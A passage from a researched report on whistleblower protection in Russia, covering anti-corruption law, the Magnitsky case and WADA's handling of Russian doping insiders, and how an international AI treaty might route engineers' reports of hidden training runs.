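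An appeal to the president or prosecutors could itself be a crime if it contains state secrets. Russian criminal law punishes people who disclose secrets entrusted to them through their work, even when no foreigner is involved, and the clerk who opens the letter may not have clearance to read it. An engineer at a defence laboratory would be safer describing the problem in general terms and asking to give the evidence to a prosecutor with clearance. The appeals law also lets an office withhold the substance of its answer if this would reveal a secret, so the engineer might learn only that officials had considered the matter.

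## Reporting corruption in Russia without a whistleblower law

Reports of corruption in Russia are covered by Federal Law No. 273-FZ of 2008 as well as the general appeals law. The 2008 law obliges many officials to report attempts to bribe them, but does much less for someone who reports a colleague or an employer. It could matter to an AI engineer because a laboratory that hides a large training run may have to bribe someone to overlook it, and bribery is a crime in Russia whether or not breaching the treaty is.

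### The duty to report a bribe

The duty to report incitement to corruption covers civil servants and municipal staff, central bank employees, holders of posts in state corporations and some other state-founded organisations, and members of regional parliaments, according to *Russia Expands the List of Individuals Obliged to Report Their Incitement*, written by HSE University's anti-corruption centre in Moscow for the university's Anti-Corruption Portal. A law of December 2022 added holders of regional public office. They have five days to tell prosecutors or another competent body. An official who does not report an attempted bribe can be dismissed.

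The duty to report might cover an engineer at a state corporation but would not cover one at a private AI company. Even the people it covers must report only attempts to corrupt them personally. If a laboratory director offered a covered engineer money to sign false power records, the engineer would have to report the offer. If the engineer instead saw a visiting inspector accept the same money from the director, only the inspector would have a duty to report it.

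The centre points out that Russian law sets no procedure for officials who learn of other people's corruption. Like any other citizen, they must follow the general rules for contacting the police or other public bodies. Most foreign whistleblowing laws, by comparison, cover a wide range of people and any corruption they learn of.

### Protection before a criminal case opens

Russian law gives an official who reports an attempted bribe, or corruption by other officials, grounds for state protection. In practice, protection mostly begins once investigators have opened a criminal case and involved the official in it. The state can then provide bodyguards, a new home or a new identity, according to the law firm Debevoise's *FCPA Update* (2017).

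Before that point, the centre found only one real safeguard. Under a presidential decree of April 2013, for a year after someone reports corruption, their employer needs the consent of a commission on official conduct to discipline them. At least a quarter of the commission's members must come from outside the organisation, so most can still work for the accused. The decree introduced the safeguard as a stopgap until proper legislation, and it covers only people in state bodies and certain related organisations.

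Employees of private companies have to rely on labour law, which lists the grounds for dismissal for cause. Debevoise notes that reporting corruption is not one of them. However, an employer can dismiss somebody for disclosing a commercial secret, and a laboratory would probably claim that its training logs were one. Russian law also did not guarantee that the identity of anyone who reported corruption would stay secret, which Debevoise thought dramatically increased the risk of retaliation.

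Myers, Stephenson and Pominov (2014), experts for the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, had reached a similar view a few years earlier. Their paper, *Protection of whistleblowers in CoE member states*, found no convincing system of whistleblower protection in Russia and warned against treating witness protection as a substitute. Witness protection measures such as bodyguards are useful to people who have received threats, but most reprisals at work do not involve physical danger.

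### How the whistleblower bill failed

For several years the Russian government seemed to agree that the law had a gap. The Labour Ministry acknowledged it in 2013, and the president's anti-corruption plan for 2014 and 2015 required the government to prepare rules to protect whistleblowers from the officials they reported. The ministry's first draft, in 2015, was a separate law that included rewards. The ministry released it for public discussion, but it did not advance further.

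In February 2017 the ministry published a shorter draft that would amend the 2008 law instead. It was meant to protect people who reported illegal activity in private companies as well as state bodies, according to the Tatarstan government's *The Ministry of Labour and Social Protection of the Russian Federation* (2017). Mondaq's *Labor Ministry Develops Draft Whistleblower Protection Act* (2017) describes three main protections:

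- free legal help, both in writing the report and in dealing with reprisals at work;
- confidentiality for the reporter's identity and the contents of the report;
- a three-year period in which the employer could dismiss, transfer or discipline the reporter only after an anti-corruption commission had discussed it.

The draft also required that prosecutors receive the commission's papers at least five working days before the meeting and the minutes afterwards. They would have to respond if the commission recommended something that might infringe the reporter's rights.

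The government submitted its bill to the State Duma in October 2017. By then the protected period was down to two years. The employer would have to invite a prosecutor to the commission's meeting, though the prosecutor could apparently decline to attend. As Debevoise reads the bill, protection would end early if the employer's internal investigation found the report unfounded. On that reading, a laboratory director accused of bribing an inspector could have commissioned the inquiry that ended protection for the engineer who reported the bribe.

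The bill let a private company use "another collegial body" in place of an official commission. Anti-Corruption Portal's *Proposals have been prepared in Russia to legislate mechanisms for protection* objects that the bill set no rules for who sat on that body. The company's director could presumably have filled it with their own deputies. The portal also doubts that free lawyers would withstand pressure, including financial pressure, from powerful people named in a report.

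Even so, the bill would have been an improvement for most employees. It would have made the reporter's identity confidential by law and required an employer to justify a dismissal in front of other people, perhaps including a prosecutor. But it covered only crimes related to corruption, so it would not have protected an engineer who reported an oversized training run that involved no corruption.

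In December 2017, the Duma passed the bill at the first of three readings. It made no further progress and failed in June 2019, according to the law firm Noerr. The Duma's reasons are unclear. The bill had obvious drafting faults, but these don't fully explain why deputies dropped a government bill they had already approved in principle, because they could have corrected the faults by amendment before the second reading.

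Nothing seems to have replaced the failed bill by December 2026. Lack of opportunity is a poor explanation, because parliament often amends the 2008 law. The State Duma's *Федеральный закон от 25 декабря 2008 г. N 273-ФЗ "О противодействии коррупции"* (2008) lists amendments from 38 dates between July 2011 and August 2024. One of these was the December 2022 law, which required more people to report bribes without giving them the bill's protections. Russia has joined the UN Convention against Corruption, but the relevant article only requires states to consider protecting people who report corruption.

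According to a guide to Russian whistleblowing systems on Mondaq, internal reporting channels at a Russian subsidiary will rarely be enough, because staff fear retaliation and doubt that local managers would handle a case objectively. The guide suggests that in most cases only an external ombudsperson would work. A foreign company might pay for one, but a Russian AI laboratory that wanted to hide a training run would be very unlikely to.

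### The Interior Ministry's rewards

While the bill was stuck in the Duma, the authorities introduced rewards. Since August 2018 the Interior Ministry, which runs the police, has been able to pay people for information that helps to solve crimes. Noerr reports that a reward can exceed 3 million roubles, then about €40,000, but doubts that money alone will persuade many people to come forward.

The scheme covers crimes in general, so it is broader than China's rewards for reporting particular kinds of company. An engineer could in principle claim a reward for evidence that a laboratory had bribed an inspector. Evidence of the training run alone would qualify only if Russia had made the run a crime.

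The engineer would also have to trust the police, who may be taking the bribes themselves or protecting the people who pay them. In China, a person who reports a laboratory to a securities regulator is dealing with an agency that has no obvious stake in the laboratory. Anyone who wants the reward in Russia must eventually be identified to the police, and Russia has no whistleblower law to keep that name from the accused.

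### The end of annual asset declarations

People who suspect an official of taking bribes often start with the official's lifestyle. From 2008, Russian civil servants had to publish their own and their close relatives' income and property. A colleague who knew that a science official lived in an expensive house could check whether the official had declared it. If not, the colleague could report the omission without having to prove that anyone had paid a bribe.

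Putin suspended publication of officials' annual financial declarations in December 2022 for the duration of the war in Ukraine, and older declarations soon began to disappear from official websites. On 18 December 2025 the Duma voted to abolish the declarations, ten days after deputies introduced the bill, according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Votes to End Annual Financial Disclosures for Officials*. The bill was due to take effect on 1 January 2026 if the upper house and Putin approved it.

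Officials would still file a declaration when they took up a new post, moved between agencies, or bought something that cost more than their family's income over the previous three years. The rest of the monitoring would move to Poseidon, a closed state database that combines information from the tax service and the financial intelligence agency. Only authorised bodies such as the presidential administration would have direct access.

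Poseidon might well catch more than the declarations did, because it is supposed to track assets in real time, while an official could leave a house off a form. But the presidential administration would decide what to do with the results, and a subordinate who noticed the house could no longer check it against a public declaration. Most of that loss dates from 2022, when publication stopped, but the 2025 vote makes it harder to reverse fully. A later government could still release the declarations filed while publication was suspended, but it would have no annual declarations for the years after the change.

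### What Sergei Magnitsky reported

Sergei Magnitsky is the best-known person in Russia to have reported official corruption and died in custody, and his case is one of the most disputed. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Magnitskiy and Others v. Russia* (2019) is the most useful source because it sets out both sides' claims and rules on some of them.

Magnitsky headed the tax practice at the Moscow office of Firestone Duncan, which advised foreign investors. One client was the Hermitage Fund, then the largest foreign investment fund in Russia, and people sometimes mistakenly describe him as its employee. Hermitage's head, William Browder, later led an international campaign over Magnitsky's death.

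In June 2007 Interior Ministry officers searched the Moscow offices of Firestone Duncan and of Hermitage's advisers. They were investigating one company for tax evasion, but also took documents and seals that belonged to other companies. In October Hermitage's subsidiaries learned that a court had transferred three of them to a new owner without Hermitage's knowledge. The subsidiaries' lawyers complained to the Prosecutor General, the prosecution service's investigators and the Interior Ministry itself. The lawyers accused two police officers, whom the judgment calls officer K. and Major Ka., of using the seized material to steal the companies.

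The Prosecutor General's office declined to open an investigation on 11 December and forwarded the complaints about the court proceedings to St Petersburg, where prosecutors later found no crime. On 26 December the Russian treasury paid 5.4 billion roubles, about $230 million, into the stolen companies' new bank accounts. The new managers had claimed a refund of all the tax the companies had paid for 2006. Hermitage's lawyers did not know about the refund when they complained, but a serious inquiry into who owned the companies might have stopped the payment.

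A special investigator opened a case on the theft of the companies in February 2008. Magnitsky concluded that the thieves had taken them to get the tax money. On 5 June he told the investigator about the change of ownership and the refund, and accused the two officers of criminal misconduct. Hermitage filed another criminal complaint on 21 July and made its allegations public, and Magnitsky discussed them with journalists.

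### Arrest and death in custody

Two days after that complaint, the head of the Interior Ministry's investigative committee merged the tax case that had led to the 2007 search with three others. One of those three, open since 2004, concerned two companies that Browder had founded. Investigators suspected them of claiming tax discounts for disabled employees who did no real work. Police arrested Magnitsky in this case on 24 November 2008 on suspicion of helping the companies evade tax, which he denied. The ministry whose officers he had accused was running the investigation.

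Magnitsky spent almost a year in custody without trial. In July 2009 a prison doctor found signs of gallstones and chronic pancreatitis, and a surgeon ordered another ultrasound scan and planned an operation. The authorities moved Magnitsky to another prison before he could have either. According to his family, the new prison had no scanner or surgical equipment. He received no medicine there for the first six weeks.

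On the morning of 16 November a doctor decided to send Magnitsky urgently to a prison with a surgical unit. Staff called an ambulance five hours later, and its crew waited more than two and a half hours to be let in. At the second prison, guards handcuffed him after doctors suspected acute psychosis. An official report recorded that a guard had also used a rubber truncheon, but the guard later said that this entry was a typing error. A psychiatric emergency team waited outside for over an hour and testified that Magnitsky, who was 37, was dead when they reached him.

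Investigators charged two prison doctors. The statute of limitations expired in the case against one, and a court acquitted the other at the prosecutor's request. In July 2013, a Moscow court found Magnitsky guilty of tax evasion, more than three years after his death.

### The family's claims, the official account and the court's findings

| Question | Magnitsky's family | Russian authorities | European Court |
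|---|---|---|---|
| Was the arrest arbitrary? | Yes, its aim was to make him incriminate himself or retract | No, there was evidence of tax evasion and a risk of flight | No |
| Was nearly a year in custody justified? | No | Yes, the case was complex | No |
| Did he get proper medical care? | No | Yes, despite some shortcomings | No, the state failed to protect his life |
| Did guards beat him? | Yes, with a truncheon | No, he caused most of the injuries himself | Guards ill-treated him |
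| Was the trial after his death fair? | No | Yes, it protected the family's interests | No |
| Did the accused officers take part in the tax fraud? | Yes | No link found | No ruling |

The court also found that the investigations into his medical care and the alleged beating were inadequate, and that he had been held in severely overcrowded cells. It awarded his widow and mother a total of €34,000.

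Both sides have tended to overstate the court's judgment. Russia's Justice Ministry announced that the court had found Magnitsky's detention fully in line with European standards, which VOA rated as misleading. The court had accepted the arrest but ruled that judges kept extending his detention without sufficient reasons. Law and Order in Russia's *ECHR Court Finds Multiple Convention Violations by Russia in the Magnitsky Case* (2019), a campaign press release, accuses the Russian government of lying about the case at every forum. That goes well beyond the judgment, which rejected some of the government's explanations but made no such finding.

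The judgment also quotes the views of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, which in a 2014 resolution referred to Magnitsky's "killers" and complained that the authorities had sent reports of the fraud to the same Interior Ministry officials accused in them. The court itself found that missed surgery may well have contributed significantly to his death. It did not rule that anyone had murdered him, and it did not need to settle the exact cause of death, on which the medical experts disagreed.

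In March 2013, Russian investigators closed the case on his death. They thought it implausible that anyone had prosecuted him out of revenge, and found no connection between the police officers and the people behind the fraud. An expert had concluded that the seals on the fraudulent documents were different from those the police had seized. The investigators also maintained that the accused officers had taken no part in the 2007 search, although according to the court's summary of the facts, one of them was there. Their findings deserve limited weight because the court criticised the same decision for ignoring evidence of the beating and the delays in getting him to hospital.

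### Was the prosecution retaliation?

The family argued that the investigators had a conflict of interest. The court accepted that such a conflict could support a claim of arbitrary arrest, but it required evidence of bad faith and found none. The tax inquiry had begun in 2004, long before Magnitsky accused anyone. A witness claimed to have received money from him for arranging sham jobs, and investigators had reports that he had sought a British visa and booked a flight to Kyiv. Neither he nor his lawyer alleged bad faith when a judge first ordered his detention.

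These are good reasons to think that the tax case had some basis, but weaker evidence that it was the real reason for the arrest. The ministry merged the four-year-old inquiry with the others two days after Hermitage's complaint, and Magnitsky was arrested only after he had accused two of the ministry's officers. The British embassy later wrote that it had no record of a visa application, though a Russian court discounted the letter because it was unsigned. Retaliation seems at least a plausible motive. Officials could also have genuinely suspected him, since it is easier to punish somebody if they can find a real offence.

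This matters to an engineer because many people in a laboratory could face a believable charge. The person with the best evidence of a hidden training run may have signed one of the false records, and even an ordinary tax or expenses problem might be enough for a charge. Neither the one-year disciplinary safeguard nor the failed bill would stop a prosecution. A criminal case was already open when Magnitsky gave his statement, so he had also passed the stage at which the Higher School of Economics found protection to be weakest.

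His case is still an imperfect precedent. He was an outside adviser to the stolen companies, whereas the engineer would be reporting an employer. He also spoke to the media, and his client was a foreign fund in a bitter dispute with Russian officials. A quiet report about a laboratory might attract much less hostility, at least until it threatened someone with as much money at stake.

The family waited almost ten years for the judgment, and Human Rights Watch (2019) listed the unjustified extensions of his detention among the judgment's main findings. Russia has since left the European human rights system, and the court cannot hear complaints about anything Russia has done since 16 September 2022. The family of an engineer who died in custody today would have no equivalent court to turn to.

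## Russian doping reports and the World Anti-Doping Agency

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is close to a treaty inspectorate for sport. It sets common rules on banned drugs and monitors whether national bodies follow them. Between 2010 and 2016, several Russian insiders came forward with evidence that their country was cheating. Unlike WHO, WADA had no duty to consult the state concerned before acting on an outside report, but it was still slow to act. One of the reports also reached the people accused in it.

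### How WADA depends on national bodies

Governments and the Olympic movement each supply half of WADA's governing members and half of its funding. Sports bodies sign its rulebook, the World Anti-Doping Code, and more than 180 countries have ratified a UNESCO convention that commits them to using it, according to Pound, McLaren and Younger (2015), in *The Independent Commission Report #1*.

National agencies do much of the testing. An officer collects an athlete's urine and seals it in two bottles, A and B. A laboratory accredited by WADA screens the A bottle, keeps the B bottle in case of a dispute, and enters the result in WADA's database. In Russia the agency was RUSADA, which the Sports Ministry financed, and the accredited laboratory was in Moscow.

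WADA could withdraw a laboratory's accreditation, but if a national agency broke the Code, WADA could only inform UNESCO and the sports bodies with power to impose penalties. Pound and colleagues found that WADA's audits of compliance were few and relied on self-reporting. In almost 12 years it had rarely, if ever, declared a signatory non-compliant. An AI treaty that relied on national authorities would have a similar weakness, because the international body would mostly see what each authority chose to pass on.

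### Vitaly Stepanov's emails

Vitaly Stepanov worked for RUSADA, and his wife Yulia was an 800-metre runner who had taken banned drugs. At the 2010 Winter Olympics in Vancouver, he told WADA officials that the Russian state supported doping and that RUSADA had a list of athletes involved, according to The Moscow Times' *WADA Aware of Russian Doping Since 2010 but Took no Action* (2016). He says he sent WADA 200 emails and 50 letters. WADA replied that it had no power to investigate inside Russia, according to Sports Illustrated's *'60 Minutes:' WADA received 200 emails from whistleblower* (2016). Stepanov spent three years wondering whether to give up. He told Reuters that he used to fall asleep calling himself an idiot, according to SBS's *Whistleblower nearly aborted efforts to expose Russian doping*.

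Craig Reedie, who became WADA's president in 2014, later defended the delay in a letter to a US Senate committee. He wrote that the Code did not give WADA the power to investigate until January 2015, and that its practice before then was to help governments and national agencies with their own investigations. In Stepanov's case, that would have meant going to the Russian authorities. *World Anti-Doping Agency leader said he lacked authority to pursue Russia* (Lardner, 2016) quotes Reedie's explanation that WADA had not shared the first reports with them because this "would have been a grave lack of judgment". WADA therefore did not refer Stepanov's case back to Russia, but it also did very little with his information.

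Others in the field thought WADA could have done more. Travis Tygart, the head of the US anti-doping agency, told WADA in December 2014 that it already had the power to investigate. WADA had employed an experienced American drug investigator, Jack Robertson, since 2011. David Howman, WADA's longtime director general, recalled thinking "We can't be the police", according to a New York Times investigation republished by Deccan Herald. The article also describes conflicts of interest among WADA's governing members, since Olympic officials might want to avoid a scandal and governments might want to protect their own athletes. The gap in the Code was probably a real obstacle, but it may also have suited some of these members.

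### Darya Pishchalnikova's email

In September 2012 WADA unexpectedly asked the Moscow laboratory to send 67 stored samples to a laboratory in Lausanne, Switzerland. Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Moscow laboratory, knew that ten of the samples contained banned drugs. That evening he replaced the urine in eight of the A bottles with clean urine from the same athletes, according to *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016). He had no clean urine for the discus thrower Darya Pishchalnikova, who had won a silver medal at the London Olympics that August, so he used a less contaminated sample of hers. He could not yet open the B bottles without breaking their caps.

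The Lausanne laboratory found a steroid in both of Pishchalnikova's bottles. On 23 December she emailed WADA, admitting she had taken banned drugs and saying Russian sports and anti-doping officials had directed her to. She alleged that Rodchenkov was swapping samples and asked WADA to retest all the B bottles in Lausanne.

Testing the B bottles would have been an easy way to check her story, because they still held the original urine. A WADA lawyer called the accusations "relatively precise" and sent the email to three senior officials, but WADA did not order the tests. In March 2013 the Lausanne laboratory destroyed all 67 samples, although WADA had told it to keep them. The laboratory blamed an administrative misunderstanding. Pound and colleagues were not satisfied with this explanation but found no evidence of deliberate wrongdoing.

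Accounts differ on how Pishchalnikova's email reached Russia. The New York Times reported that WADA sent it to athletics officials, including some of the Russians she had accused. WADA told the Sports Integrity Initiative, a news site, that it had followed protocol by forwarding the email to the IAAF, as the world athletics federation was then called, and that the IAAF had passed it to the Russian athletics federation. Even on WADA's account, the email reached the accused. The IAAF was also a poor choice of recipient because its treasurer, Valentin Balakhnichev, was then president of the Russian federation. WADA may not have known how corrupt the IAAF was, but Balakhnichev's two posts were public knowledge.

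In April 2013, the Russian federation banned Pishchalnikova for ten years. She had been suspended since 31 October, well before she wrote to WADA, though the timing of the ban looks like retaliation. She had already served one doping ban and could have received a life ban for a second offence, according to The Moscow Times' *Olympian Fails Drug Test, Now Faces Life Ban* (2012). The Mail on Sunday later alleged that Vitaly Mutko, the sports minister, had threatened her with a life ban unless she withdrew her allegations. If so, officials used a genuine offence to silence her.

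Pishchalnikova also had a selfish reason to write, because the Code allows shorter bans for athletes who help expose doping. But Rodchenkov later confirmed her central claim when he admitted swapping the A samples.

### The 2014 broadcast and the first inquiry

Robertson eventually leaked information to the press. ProPublica reports that he wanted to put pressure on Reedie, who he thought preferred to settle matters privately with Russian officials. Stepanov says WADA steered him and his wife, Yulia Stepanova, to German television, and the two accounts may describe the same events. Stepanova had secretly recorded coaches and athletes discussing drugs. The broadcaster ARD showed the couple's evidence on 3 December 2014, after they had left Russia.

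Less than two weeks later, WADA named the members of an independent commission led by its former president, Richard Pound. Stepanov had first approached the agency in Vancouver almost five years earlier.

In Russia, the Sports Ministry let RUSADA, one of the accused bodies, investigate itself. Mutko told the commission he was disgusted with the whistleblowers. Rodchenkov destroyed 1,417 samples before WADA inspectors arrived that December, although WADA had told him in writing to preserve samples. He later admitted he had wanted to limit the audit. The inspectors still seized more than 3,500 other samples.

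The commission reported in November 2015 that doping was widespread in Russian athletics and that the FSB, Russia's security service, had intimidated the laboratory's staff. It could not corroborate claims that the Sports Ministry directly influenced RUSADA or the laboratory, but it did not believe the ministry was unaware of the interference. It also found that Rodchenkov had asked for money to hide positive tests and recommended removing him permanently.

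### Rodchenkov's account and the physical evidence

Rodchenkov went to the United States, and in May 2016 he told the New York Times how the laboratory had cheated at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a law professor who had served on the first commission, to investigate. McLaren published reports in July and December 2016.

When a Russian sample screened positive in Moscow, the laboratory told the ministry, which could order it to "save" the athlete. If it did, the laboratory entered a negative result in WADA's database. McLaren had records of more than 500 such false results. The method worked only if the sample stayed under the laboratory's control until someone destroyed it, so WADA's request for the 67 samples caused alarm. By early 2013, the FSB had found a way to remove the caps from B bottles and put them back without obvious damage.

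At Sochi, staff passed sample bottles at night through a hole in the wall to a neighbouring room. An FSB officer took the B bottles away and returned them open. Staff then replaced the urine with clean urine the athlete had provided before the Games and passed the bottles back. McLaren identified more than 1,000 Russian athletes who had taken part in or benefited from efforts to hide positive tests between 2011 and 2015.

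Rodchenkov was an awkward witness. The first commission had rejected his explanation for destroying the samples, and he had a personal interest in blaming his superiors. McLaren argued that he had good reason to be truthful, because the United States might deport him if he lied. But someone who needed protection might also have told investigators what they wanted to hear. The physical evidence is more convincing:

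| What investigators checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Salt levels in samples from Sochi | Eight samples had levels impossible in a healthy person |
| DNA in samples from women's ice hockey players | Two contained male DNA |
| Caps from 44 B bottles used at Sochi | Caps from 12 medal winners had marks that indicated tampering |
| DNA in 26 samples from a list of suspicious ones held in Moscow in December 2014 | Ten had mismatches or other inconsistencies |
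| Retests of London samples from 16 athletes on a secret pre-Games testing list | Four contained a steroid named in the evidence against them |

Much of this evidence was available because Russia did not control it. WADA had seized the samples from Moscow, and the International Olympic Committee (IOC) held those from London. McLaren asked for the Moscow laboratory's computer records but did not get them, and Russian investigators had sealed the laboratory's sample store. His team recovered documents from Rodchenkov's hard drives and checked that the files dated from the time of the events.

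This evidence proved the existence of the scheme better than it proved what each athlete had done. In February 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) overturned the IOC's sanctions against 28 Russian athletes over Sochi because there was not enough evidence against them individually. However, a positive test is not always necessary to find that an athlete broke doping rules. In *CAS 2019/A/6167 Ekaterina Galitskaia vs IAAF*, the athlete appealed against an arbitrator's finding that she had done so, although she had no official positive result.

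### State involvement and Russia's response

McLaren concluded that the Sports Ministry had directed the manipulation of samples with the FSB's active help. In an affidavit, Rodchenkov (2017) named Mutko and his deputy, Yury Nagornykh, as the organisers of the Sochi scheme and said the ministry had paid for it. The ministry clearly ordered the violation. There is less evidence about the national leadership. An IOC inquiry led by Samuel Schmid, a former Swiss president, reported in December 2017 that it had found no documented evidence that the highest state authority supported or knew about the scheme.

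Domestic channels would probably have failed an insider whether or not Putin knew of the doping scheme. Even if he did not, his office could have forwarded a letter about it to the Sports Ministry, unless the letter accused the ministry itself. An insider who went to law enforcement would have been asking Russian investigators to pursue the FSB.

Russian officials acknowledged that the country had a doping problem but denied that the state ran a doping programme. After McLaren's first report, the government suspended Nagornykh and two other officials and later dismissed them. McLaren took this as implicit confirmation of the report, though the government may only have wanted to limit the damage before the Rio Olympics. The government promoted Mutko to deputy prime minister that October. A Moscow court later ordered Rodchenkov's arrest in his absence.

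The Stepanovs also suffered for going public. The IAAF cleared Yulia to compete as a neutral athlete, but the IOC kept her out of the Rio Games because of her earlier doping ban.

### What WADA changed

Pound and colleagues thought that WADA was poorly equipped to use its new investigative powers. They found that it offered whistleblowers little beyond a hotline and needed a programme to assist and protect them. In March 2017, WADA opened Speak Up!, an online platform where people can report doping, anonymously if they wish, and exchange messages with its investigators. WADA promises in its whistleblower policy to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential. A new compliance standard in 2018 let WADA seek penalties against non-compliant agencies, with CAS deciding disputed cases.

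Since 2021 the World Anti-Doping Code has treated retaliation against someone who reports doping as a separate offence, punishable by a ban from sport of two years to life. The threat of a ban might deter a coach or a federation president, but would do little to protect an informant from the FSB.

The best evidence that insiders continued to help WADA comes from the Moscow laboratory's database. In late 2017 a whistleblower, not necessarily using Speak Up!, gave WADA a copy. In January 2019 WADA obtained the official version from Russia. Investigators compared the two and found that someone had deleted test results and planted messages that appeared to incriminate Rodchenkov. WADA declared RUSADA non-compliant that December. Sports bodies used the data to punish more than 200 Russian athletes. In June 2022 athletics investigators were still notifying athletes about tests from 2012 that the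 laboratory had reported as negative.

RUSADA was still non-compliant in November 2026, according to Teige's *Who Checks Russia’s Skiers?* (2026). Balakirev reports in *Антидопинговое законодательство в РФ приведено в соответствие с кодексом WADA* that Putin had approved changes in June to bring Russian sports law into line with the World Anti-Doping Code. In August the sports minister, Mikhail Degtyarev, expected WADA to reinstate RUSADA that autumn, after a legal settlement and an audit, according to the state news site Vesti.

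RUSADA's head, Veronika Loginova, said that WADA's experts were unwilling to visit Russia for the audit for safety reasons, according to Lenta.ru's *WADA побоялось проводить очный аудит РУСАДА в России* (2026). Staff of an AI inspectorate could be just as unwilling to go, even if the state invited them.

WADA may also be losing leverage. *Where Can Russian Athletes Compete After the IOC's Provisional Ban Lift?* (Garvey, 2026) reports that the IOC provisionally lifted a separate ban on Russia's Olympic committee in July 2026, and that Russian athletes had begun returning to international competition well before that. Russia therefore has less to gain from WADA's approval than it did when most sports excluded its athletes.

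### Evidence an AI inspectorate may lack

Urine samples are unusually good evidence for checking an insider's account. Each sample comes from a known athlete on a known date, and a foreign laboratory can test it years later with better methods. The Lausanne laboratory could have checked Pishchalnikova's main allegation without interviewing anyone in Russia.

A training run leaves evidence too, such as logs, power readings and the finished model, but the company normally keeps all of it on its own computers. Managers could delete the model or edit the logs before inspectors arrived. Chip purchases and electricity use leave traces elsewhere, but those traces would mainly show that the company had a large computing cluster. They might not show whether it had used the cluster for one illegal training run or many legal ones.

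An engineer who copied the logs could supply something like the whistleblower's copy of the Moscow database. WADA had two versions of that database to compare, as well as some of the original samples, so it was able to show that Russia had altered the database. An AI inspectorate might have only the engineer's copy, which the government could dismiss as a forgery.

A state may also learn from inspections what to hide. McLaren found that each WADA intervention led the Russians to improve their methods, as when the request for the 67 samples made opening B bottles a priority. If an AI inspectorate asked for a particular kind of log, a laboratory that wanted to cheat could start producing a false one for the next visit. An insider might be the only person who could tell inspectors the log was false.

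## Could an AI treaty send reports through national authorities?

An AI treaty would probably require each member state to name a national authority, an office that carries out the treaty at home and deals with its international body. The drafters would have to decide whether an engineer's report should go to that office, the international body, or both. Researchers who work on treaty verification mostly want insiders to be able to contact foreign or international verifiers directly, but one full draft treaty also includes domestic channels.

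### What researchers have proposed

The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

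Under Article X of the draft, a new international body would run secure channels that accept anonymous reports, and member states would set up "domestic channels interoperable with" them. A web version, *Article X*, has the same two kinds of channel, and neither version defines "interoperable". It could mean only that the two systems use the same forms and encryption, so national authorities could still decide what to forward. It could also mean that every report filed at home reaches the international body automatically. China and the United States could sign the treaty with different readings of the word, and might not discover the disagreement until somebody filed a report.

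As written, the draft treaty would require member states to protect whistleblowers from dismissal, prosecution, imprisonment and travel restrictions, and to offer them and their families asylum and safe-conduct papers. Mistreating a whistleblower or leaking a protected identity would violate the treaty. The protections cover people who inform the international body "or a Party", so a Chinese engineer could lawfully report to the US government under the treaty. Article 111 of China's Criminal Law can punish such a report, so China would have to give up part of its secrecy law, a much bigger concession than opening a hotline.

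Another clause in the 2025 paper would weaken these protections by requiring the international body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered, to support their own checks. The clause makes no exception for reports about those two countries. The body would still have to protect identities, so it could presumably remove the engineer's name, but the Chinese government would receive the substance of the report and might work out who wrote it. The web version of the article does not include this clause.

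The two versions also differ on challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The 2025 paper requires the treaty's executive council to approve each one by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The web version requires only a majority, so no single member could block an inspection if the council had more than two members.

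Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) rely less on hotlines in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND. A state that wants to silence its staff can film them and tamper with their computers, so even encrypted messages may not be safe. The paper proposes that the laboratory regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier physically secures. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long conversation would not reveal who had made a report.

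Inside, employees could read the laboratory's declarations about their own work and report anything that did not match what they knew. In a simple version, each side would post a guard at the computer, and neither guard could see the screen. The laboratory and the verifier would agree in advance on what the verifier could ask. Employees could not hand over models or code, and the laboratory could ask them afterwards whether the verifier had pressed for trade secrets.

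Regular visits would make contact with foreigners much less suspicious, because everyone on the list would have to go. But the laboratory could leave people off the list. Baker and colleagues suggest checking it against publications, social media and the usual size of such teams, and note that coworkers could reveal an omission. They concede that a state might still confine a violation to a small, loyal group. The method would also be hard to extend to large suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

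Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a similar scheme at a neutral facility. A whistleblower and their family could then stay permanently in a third country. In another version, large groups enter information into a digital system over many days, and the verifier sees only anonymised results at the end. Harack and colleagues are more doubtful than the RAND team about relying on human sources when the stakes are high, because a state can usually make sure people who know about a serious violation are loyal or unavailable.

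An earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), is more optimistic. It calls for asylum and for reporting channels "robust to intense state surveillance", and rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible within a year. A year seems enough to build a website and hire staff, but short for building a channel that Chinese or Russian security services could not monitor.

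*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) compares 28 ways to check that nobody is doing banned AI research, and concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best at finding covert projects. Scher would add financial rewards and have world leaders declare that secret AI work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. This declaration could also help a domestic channel, because a city official could hardly present a hidden training run as loyal initiative after Xi Jinping had publicly condemned such work. But Scher does not want states to investigate themselves, and suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country has accepted.

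Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that half of 30 well-known whistleblowers first reported inside their own organisation, but over 80% made their last report to an outside party. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. The sample contains only famous, successful cases, and 73% of them occurred in the United States, where going outside the organisation seldom risks a treason charge. Still, it suggests that many people try a nearby channel first and look for another when it fails, and a treaty with only a domestic channel would not give them another.

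### Four possible routes

| Route | What happens to the engineer's report | Who could bury it |
|---|---|---|
| National only | The national authority investigates and tells the international body what it chooses | The national authority or its superiors |
| National first, with a copy | The national authority investigates, but the international body gets a copy at once and can act after a deadline | The national authority, if it controls the copying |
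| Parallel | The engineer chooses between the two offices or uses both | Whichever office the engineer chose, unless the engineer used both |
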